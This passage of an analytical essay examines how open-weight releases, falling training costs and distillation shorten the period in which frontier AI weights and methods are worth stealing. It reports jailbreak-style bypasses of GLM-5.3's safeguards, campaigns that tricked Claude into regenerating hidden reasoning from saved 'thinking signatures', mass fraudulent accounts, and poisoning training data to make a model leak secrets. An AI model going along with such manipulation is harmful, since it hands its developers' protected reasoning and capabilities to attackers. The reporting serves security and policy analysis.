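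The difference was starker on a test of writing exploits for 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The test awards points for each stage on the way to a working attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not reach the last stage, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, for any of the flaws, while the best US models reached it for 20 on average.

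Raschka calculated that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind closed models when its weights were released. That lag badly understates the value of keeping a model like Mythos Preview secret in July. A stolen copy could have written exploits that no downloadable model could write, even if their general scores were similar.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, within weeks of AISI's warning. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model could find and exploit flaws. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested the model at Anthropic and reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that it too could build exploits from start to finish, about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

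Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open release is dangerous, but others found much the same. Researchers at Epoch gave GLM-5.3 Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws behind them and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The security firm Irregular saw the model complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model, though still behind the leading closed ones.

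It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 fully equalled Mythos Preview. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed GLM-5.3 on a version of Epoch's index built from hacking tests, where it scored about as high as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* by Mantell and Stewart (2026), counts those months back from late October, which gives a date between late March and late April. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the index can't show whether GLM-5.3 equalled it. The index suggests a lag of about five months on the day GLM-5.3's weights came out, since they had been public for almost two months by October.

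The newest official test is from December. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, five months after Anthropic released Mythos 5, and AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held. AISI had described this spring's jump as one of the largest it had seen, so open-weight developers can evidently match even a big jump in about the usual time. However, this evidence comes from only one jump, in an ability that many companies were racing to improve.

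Progress may already have sped up again. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's general index in November. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, came out about two months earlier and scored 166. At the earlier pace, an eight-point gain would have taken more than six months.

### Smaller machines

A published model is a substitute only for people who can run it, and Kimi K3 needs two large servers. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming computer's graphics chip match frontier performance within a year. This is faster than Toner's "couple of years", although small models may be especially likely to do better on benchmarks than in practice.

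The delay before a frontier capability fits on consumer hardware matters less for weight security than for other controls, since a stolen frontier model also needs large servers. During the delay, anyone who wants to misuse the capability has to own or rent servers, and a government can ask rental companies to watch for them. That stops working after about a year, when the capability fits on consumer hardware.

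### Weights are older than their release

Every lag so far starts on the day a closed model became available, but a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5.

These months add to the time that weights need protection. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was released around June 9. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher, followed 148 days later, on November 4. Adding the 114 days before Fable 5's release gives 262 days, or between eight and nine months, from the end of its training to the release of an open-weight model that matched or beat it. The wait would be somewhat shorter if another open-weight model had passed Fable 5 in between. The table lists a lag of 64 days for the same Kimi model.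 Both figures are correct, but 262 days is much closer to what a security team at Anthropic would have needed to know.

The lag could be larger for models that developers never release. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Published estimates of the lag don't include such models. If the companies stopped releasing their best models, open-weight models would soon seem to catch up with the frontier, while their lag behind the companies' internal models might be growing. Competitors also can't train on the outputs of a model they can't access, which probably slows them down. The published lags are therefore best read as minimums for the weights most worth stealing.

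Open-weight developers also keep their models private for a time before releasing the weights. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in October and published the weights in November, and Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks before anyone could download it. A Chinese state laboratory with access to these companies' models would therefore have a substitute for a closed model somewhat earlier than a criminal in another country. Based on the known dates, the difference is weeks, much less than the months for which closed developers keep their models private.

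### Who will keep publishing

Keeping the lag to a few months depends on a handful of companies, mostly Chinese, continuing to give away models that are expensive to make. By Raschka's figures, the best open-weight model from any country was about three months behind closed models on December 3, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was about six months behind. If the Chinese companies stopped releasing models, the lag would roughly double at once, then keep growing until somebody else published a better one.

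Some Chinese developers already keep their stronger models closed. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, but Epoch lists Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the company's service. A developer that sells access has an obvious reason to withhold the weights once its model is good enough to attract customers.

Worries about misuse could also slow publication. Z.ai delayed its release by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify them. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's delay barely changed the lag, but it set a precedent, and a company that finds more dangerous capabilities in its next model might wait for months.

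The Chinese government may have more influence than any of the companies. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the draft controls would apply to deploying restricted models overseas, but not to giving foreigners access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

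The draft falls far short of banning open-weight models, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. But a company whose next model falls under the controls might need a licence to publish the weights, but not to sell access to the model. Even a simplified licence lets officials delay or refuse a release, so the draft would, if anything, push developers towards keeping their models closed.

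Such rules would affect some thieves more than others. A criminal group outside China would wait longer for a substitute, so a stolen American model would stay useful to it for longer. A Chinese state laboratory could presumably still use the models that Chinese companies had stopped publishing. The controls would not restore the value of keeping a model secret if Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched it, because of the exemption and the many copies already on other people's machines.

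## How cheaper training brings the same capability within reach

If companies stopped publishing strong models, an actor without a stolen copy would have to train its own. Training gets cheaper every year as researchers improve their methods and data. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a level that others have already reached.

Leading developers reach new levels of capability mostly by using more computation. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Computation explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the best models, which used about 5,000 times more computation at the end of the period than at the start. Meanwhile, the computation needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version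 of the MMLU exam, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

### From a smaller budget to a date

Suppose the computation needed for some capability falls by a factor g each year, and an actor can afford only 1/k of what the original developer used. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. He can afford it once gᵗ = k, which gives

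t = ln k / ln g

Someone with a tenth of the original computation (k = 10) waits about 2.1 years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and just under seven months if g is 60. Each further tenfold reduction in computation adds the same wait. A group with $5 million that wants to match a $500 million training run would therefore wait about four years at g = 3 and two years at g = 10.

If chips get cheaper, so that the computation a dollar buys doubles every two years, the wait falls from 2.1 years to about 1.6. But the final training run is only part of the cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), notes that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training its V3 model left out earlier research and experiments. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A follower can probably skip some of the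 leader's failed experiments, but not all of them, so k should compare whole research programmes where possible.

Open-weight models with the same capability have usually come out before most of these dates, so training a substitute matters mainly to state laboratories, which might have a third of the leader's computation rather than a hundredth. It would matter to everyone else if developers stopped publishing weights.

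### Estimates from 2 to 60

The usual estimate of past progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold each year. This estimate covers only the first stage of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study that is probably the same one.

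Newer estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher fitted a line to the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, to estimate how fast the requirement fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted more was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

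Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. With their main method, they estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold per year. Two other methods gave tenfold and twentyfold falls. Ho later reviewed the literature for Epoch AI and estimated a fall of about tenfold per year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he acknowledged that his estimate might vary from day to day.

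| Estimate | Yearly fall in computation | Wait with a third of the computation | Wait with a tenth | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.0 year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 0.6–1.6 years | 1.3–3.3 years | 2.6–6.6 years |
| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 10-fold | 0.5 years | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
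| Scher, measured | 16- to 60-fold | 0.3–0.4 years | 0.6–0.8 years | 1.1–1.7 years |

### Why the estimates disagree

Too few models have known training computation to estimate reliably how fast the requirement falls. A line through a handful of points can have almost any slope, and for one of Scher's capability levels it implies that the computation needed falls 30,000-fold a year. An example in Ho's review gives an even less plausible rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the computation. If that rate continued for a year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. Progress looks faster when the first model to reach a capability level used more computation than it needed.

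More elaborate statistics don't solve the problem. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth.

Tuning for public tests makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. It also makes the requirement for a given capability seem to fall faster than it does. Ho thinks this calls for only a modest correction, since the newer models also improve at other things.

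The second stage of training is another source of uncertainty. Ho and a colleague estimated that it improved early reasoning models' scores on science and mathematics tests as much as ten times more computation in the first stage would have. Companies rarely publish how much computation the second stage takes, so most estimates either ignore its benefits or count them without including all the computation it required. Reasoning models also need more computation for each answer, which training figures don't include.

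Even estimates that agree may be measuring different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three estimates of about three- or fourfold progress a year and argues that two concern the cost of training a model, while the third concerns the cost of running one. Some studies also try to exclude distillation, where a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, although a developer trying to catch up would gladly use it.

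The estimate from Mertens and colleagues depends heavily on which developers are counted. Over the roughly 27 months from January 2023 to March 2025, their 50-fold fall among major developers works out to about sixfold a year. The 8,000-fold fall, which includes small developers, is closer to 60-fold a year. Including small developers therefore moves the estimate for the same exam from near the bottom of the published range to the top, though some of those small models may simply be good at the exam. Ho's figure of tenfold a year seems a sensible middle value for planning, but a developer that needs to be cautious should also plan for threefold, because at the slower rate its weights stay worth stealing for longer.

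### Gains that only large runs get

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace the historical gains to particular inventions. The 2024 study implies that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements, the improvements combined raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100.

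Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023 gives the transformer an advantage of about 350-fold. Better balancing model size against the amount of training text contributes a further factor of 3.7.

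With the smaller improvements, the total comes to 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of this, measured in logarithms. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, a decade of better algorithms may have saved only a factor of 20. Over ten years, better chips alone would give a factor of 32. (The figures for large runs are a long extrapolation, since the biggest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million weights.)

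Like Toner, *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models could become too cheap to train for governments to keep track of them, perhaps even trainable on a single consumer chip. If the efficiency gains depend on scale, they help less with training a strong model on a few chips. That would put this point further off than the headline rates suggest, which is mildly good for secrecy.

The effect is much weaker for a serious competitor. Nobody will match a frontier model with a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, since LLaMA's was about 50 million times larger. In the extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year while training budgets grow 4.1-fold. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the computation would still get a little under half of the gain, which a state laboratory could accept.

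Past rates are also a poor guide to the future because efficiency gains depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing as training runs get larger, but the same series of models shows no growth in efficiency when compared with an ordinary modern transformer. Anyone trying to match a 2026 frontier model already uses transformers and can't gain from switching to them again. The compute needed will keep falling only if something else reduces it.

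*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that progress has favoured large training runs because the leading companies kept making their runs larger. Researchers who faced a long-term shortage of computation might instead learn to make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A state laboratory cut off from the best chips would have reason to do this.

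### Better data

Much of what people call algorithmic progress may be progress in data. Millidge (2025) argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that from 2022 to 2024 the field largely scaled up models and data, and that new algorithms had only recently begun to contribute more. Developers used to train on raw web pages, but they now filter the pages heavily and add text that other models have written for training.

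In *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published training recipe and one public collection of text from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with different combinations of recipe and collection. Over the whole period, better data reduced the compute needed for training by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection was selected from a far larger share of the web, using a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

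Their combined gain was only 1.57-fold a year, about half the historical estimate. But the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, too little to benefit from many improvements, and none of the runs tested text written by models. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. If so, better data helps small developers most, unlike the transformer, which helped large ones.

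A follower can download public collections of text, but he can't download the private data on which OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars, including practice tasks for training agents. He can get around this by training his own model on the outputs of one that has already learned from that data.

The rate could also change if AI systems take over more of the research. Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or more human researchers in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, and the rate of efficiency progress affected the outcome more than all the other inputs combined. Such an acceleration would first benefit whoever had the best models and the chips to run them as researchers. Followers might fall further behind the frontier even as today's capabilities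 became cheap.

### Stealing the method

A thief can shorten the wait for cheaper training by stealing algorithmic insights instead of weights. These are techniques or know-how that make AI models better or cheaper, such as a new way to filter data or keep a large training run stable. Stolen weights give the thief one model, but a stolen insight can improve every model he trains afterwards.

By the formula, a stolen insight that cuts the required computation to a third is worth roughly a year of ordinary progress at g = 3, or about six months at g = 10. The thief stays that far ahead of where he would otherwise have been until the time he would have found the insight himself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. Someone who stole this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but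 could have made every later model much more useful.

An insight is only useful to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A criminal group that steals the recipe for a $500 million training run can't do much except sell it. Even a group that can afford a small run may gain little, because a method that saves a lot in a huge run may save hardly anything in a small one. Insights about improving a finished model are an exception because they are often cheap to apply. They could let a small team make a downloadable model much more dangerous.

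### Why insights are harder to keep secret

A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, and a terabyte is a lot of data to move unnoticed. But algorithmic insights also exist in code, slides, chat messages and employees' memories. Some are very short, and participants in RAND's workshop said that an idea as important as the one behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

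The RAND report, published in July 2026, lists 44 ways to steal insights, in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier study of weights, but six are specific to insights. These six include learning secrets from former employees, drawing them out of current employees in conversation, and reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. An attacker could also plant material in the training data so that the finished model reveals insights.

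The twenty experts RAND consulted worried most about people. They judged several attacks feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, including those that use exposed passwords, badly configured systems or former employees who reveal too much. These attacks rely on the defender's mistakes and need little skill.

RAND sets out five levels of protection for sensitive research, each meant to stop a stronger attacker. They match the levels in its scale for weights, and their measures are added to those that protect the weights. The lowest two are mostly good office practice, such as encrypting laptops and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third should stop criminal syndicates and most insiders. At this level, the company divides its research into formal compartments with code names and monitors what passes between them. The fourth is meant to stop ordinary operations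 by leading intelligence agencies. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a spy who controls every server in one compartment still can't read the files in another.

The fifth security level, meant to defend against the most important operations of the most capable states, requires isolated buildings and bans remote work on the protected insights. It may also include living quarters on site. Researchers make progress partly by combining ideas from different teams, so besides costing money, this level would slow the work it protects.

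### Do insights outlast weights?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an insight's "shelf life" as depending on when a better method replaces it and when somebody else discovers it independently. This can take weeks or years, depending largely on how visible the insight is. Outsiders can easily notice and copy the idea of reasoning models, for example, as DeepSeek did within months of o1-preview. But they might see no trace of a subtle trick in how a company trains its models.

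Mertens and colleagues found some evidence that private methods last. Among smaller models, some developers needed up to 61 times less computation than others to reach the same performance. But the study gives only one average efficiency for each developer over the whole period, so it can't show how long any particular secret lasted. Two models from the same company could also differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Much of a company's advantage therefore probably doesn't come from methods it uses on every model, let alone methods a thief could copy.

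A secret method probably stays valuable to a rival laboratory with plenty of chips for longer than the weights of any model built with it. A public model may match those weights within a year, while the method can still improve the next model and the one after. The weights are more valuable if the thief can't train large models, or if anyone can infer the method from the product. No one seems to have directly measured how long secret methods stay valuable, so the first judgement is much less certain than the second.

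Keeping training methods secret also affects how long weights need protection, because every leaked method helps others train substitutes. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress in shared methods alone cut the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5-fold a year. With private methods included, the fall among major developers was about sixfold a year. Very roughly, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computation would need 1.8 years to match the leader's current model using shared methods alone, and 1.3 years using the private ones as well.

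## Copying a model's abilities through its outputs

A follower who lacks the leader's data and methods can still learn from the leader's finished model through distillation, which means sending the model questions and training another model on the answers. Distillation requires an account with the developer but not access to the weights, so it can begin the day a model goes on sale.

### From questions to a new model

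The copier needs a student model, either its own or an open-weight one, that has already been through the first and most expensive stage of training. The copier collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming, and sends them to the stronger model, the teacher. It discards the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. The procedure is the same as in ordinary training, except that the text comes from the teacher.

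The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, used more information. A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next. After "the cat sat on the", a teacher might give "mat" 60%, "floor" 30% and "sofa" 10%. The student learns to match all of these numbers. If p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p_S(v) is the student's, training reduces

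L = −Σ p_T(v) log p_S(v), summed over all tokens v

A customer of a closed model sees only the token the teacher sampled. If that was "mat", the student can only reduce −log p_S(mat), and it can't learn from this example that "floor" was also a good choice. Averaged over many samples, this loss equals the one computed from the teacher's full probabilities, so the student can learn the same thing from text but needs more examples. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open-weight model Olmo 3, points out that the original distillation method is impossible through a commercial service, because customers don't get the information it needs. He thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for what companies do today.

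A reasoning model's most useful output to copy is its written reasoning, which shows the student model how to reach the answer, so developers hide or summarise it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this. Claude's replies included a "thinking signature", a reference that lets the model look up its hidden reasoning later in a conversation. The two companies saved the signature, started a new session and persuaded Claude to turn it back into text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

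Copiers also use the teacher model to help develop their own models. Z.ai had Claude score training data, write practice tasks and clean up reasoning Z.ai had already collected, and Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments for its own models. This saves researchers' time, though it doesn't look much like copying answers.

### The campaigns of 2026

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. The company had traced over 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot (3.4 million) and DeepSeek (150,000). When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

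Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, known as transfer stations, that run large numbers of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. Banning the accounts helps only briefly. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool.

The numbers were much larger by September, when Anthropic reported totals for five laboratories, each for a different period. The last column divides each total by the length of its period.

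| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total was about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The report also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of running its own reselling service through a shell company, but gives no totals for either.

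Other published totals are lower because they cover earlier periods. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges. That combines the February disclosure with one from June, in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges made between April 22 and June 5. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

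The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of copying. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean data. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but part of the traffic only served its customers.

On September 8, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the accusation official in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and lists the American models that the agencies believe they copied from. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the copying, and they allege that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

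Some of the details are wrong, or at least badly worded. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but the dates would still be wrong. This is a reason not to rely on the lists of models, though it doesn't undermine the main accusation, for which Anthropic has separate evidence.

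On September 30, OpenAI followed with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

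### The replies from China

*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" and that the ministry urged Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Mao said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026). The commerce ministry gave a more substantive answer through a spokesperson, who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

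The ministry is right that distillation is an ordinary technique. Anthropic and the US agencies agree, but they object to the fake accounts and the breach of terms of service. Some large American companies worry that policymakers will miss this distinction. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, defending distillation as an essential technique and asking for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction.

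Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot AI's enterprise business, told reporters in July that Kimi K3 was not a distilled copy of an existing model and that its gains came from original work on its architecture. He said a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) gets as much from 20 trillion tokens of training text as would otherwise take 40 trillion. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who attacked Kimi K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not explain its performance.

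*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, joking that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 on July 15. Raschka's dates put Fable's release around June 9, which would allow five weeks. Either gap is evidence against the idea that K3 is entirely a copy of Fable, since nobody trains a model of that size so quickly. But the timing doesn't rule out what the agencies allege, because Moonshot could have added Fable's outputs in the last stage of training, when K3 was otherwise finished.

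### How much computation distillation saves

The accusations show that the copying was extensive, but not how much it helped. The best public attempt to measure this is Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), in which Anson Ho asks whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computation can keep up. Part of his evidence comes from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own R1 model. The table gives each model's percentage score on two sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and on graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The sizes count the weights a model uses for each token.

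| Model | Weights in use | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-weight student kept 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA, where the smallest student scored little better than the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Ho estimates that distillation reduced the computation needed for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but only several-fold for GPQA. Someone who tested only on MATH would therefore greatly overestimate how much of the teacher's ability had been copied.

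Broader evidence also suggests that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, and distillation was one of several reasons. OpenAI's "mini" models are plausibly several times smaller than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. Ho calls the evidence patchy. He tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computation several-fold but doesn't close it, although it can save much more computation for someone who wants only a narrow ability.

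Copying a model doesn't take much data either. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would be at least 1.5 trillion tokens, several hundred times what was needed to distil R1. So the copiers probably have enough text.

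In one respect, the R1 experiment makes distillation look more effective than it would be for an outsider, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and had all of its reasoning. Someone copying Claude gets summaries of its reasoning, plus whatever full reasoning they can extract before Anthropic blocks the method.

The formula for catch-up progress converts a saving in computation into time. If distillation cuts the computation needed threefold, it saves ln 3 / ln g years, where g is the factor by which the computation needed falls each year. That is about six months if g is 10 and a year if g is 3. With this saving, a company with a tenth of the leader's computation would still wait about six months if g is 10. A state laboratory with a third of the leader's computation would wait only as long as it takes to collect the data and train. These savings are probably overestimates, since the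 measured values of g come partly from models that had already benefited from distillation.

### Core or shortcut?

Lambert, writing in Interconnects in February, was more sceptical. He accepted that the Moonshot and MiniMax data could meaningfully improve the second stage of training, but would not call distillation a crucial factor in what Chinese laboratories achieve at that stage. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect. Using a teacher model's answers well is itself a research problem, and researchers have seen many cases where a particular teacher made the student model worse.

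His main reason is reinforcement learning, the kind of training that now produces the strongest reasoning models and agents. The model attempts a task, a program or another model checks the result, and training strengthens whatever led to success. The student has to make the attempts itself, because it needs to learn from its own mistakes, and generating them takes most of the computation. A teacher can supply tasks and grade the results, but it can't make the attempts. Ho agrees that a copier therefore still needs a lot of chips and the engineering to use them.

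The American agencies take nearly the opposite view. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy and claim that it makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate how many months or dollars it saves. They infer its importance from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence. A company would also go to a lot of trouble for a useful supplement, especially when it can't buy enough chips and access to somebody else's model is the easiest way to get more computation.

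Benchmark trends cannot settle the question either. By SCSP's reading of Epoch's index, Chinese models were about 26 points behind American ones in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025 and about 9 points behind in November 2025. According to the agencies, the copying continued while the gap widened in 2025, but the gap might have widened more without it. SCSP warns that such data cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

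Lambert and Ho have the better argument about the limits of distillation, which can't replace the first stage of training or the copier's own reinforcement learning. But both wrote before the largest campaigns. DeepSeek went from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to 12.1 million in two weeks of July, so Lambert's verdict on DeepSeek no longer holds. Anthropic also reports, without giving figures, that distillation brought significant gains in its own experiments from fewer exchanges than the laboratories had collected. Distillation may well be central to the second stage of training at some of these companies, but nobody has shown that it is central to the whole model. Roughly six months to a year seems a reasonable upper estimate of the time it saves.

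### Release starts the clock

Distillation requires a model's outputs, which most copiers can't get until the model is released. Suppose a developer keeps a finished model private for four months, and a rival using distillation matches it five months after release. A thief who takes the weights at the end of training is nine months ahead of that rival, while a thief who takes the same weights on release day is only five months ahead. If the developer never releases the model, the rival can't distil it and has to catch up by slower methods.

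For this reason, secret weights protect an unreleased model better than a released one. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. All the distillation campaigns it found targeted models on general sale.

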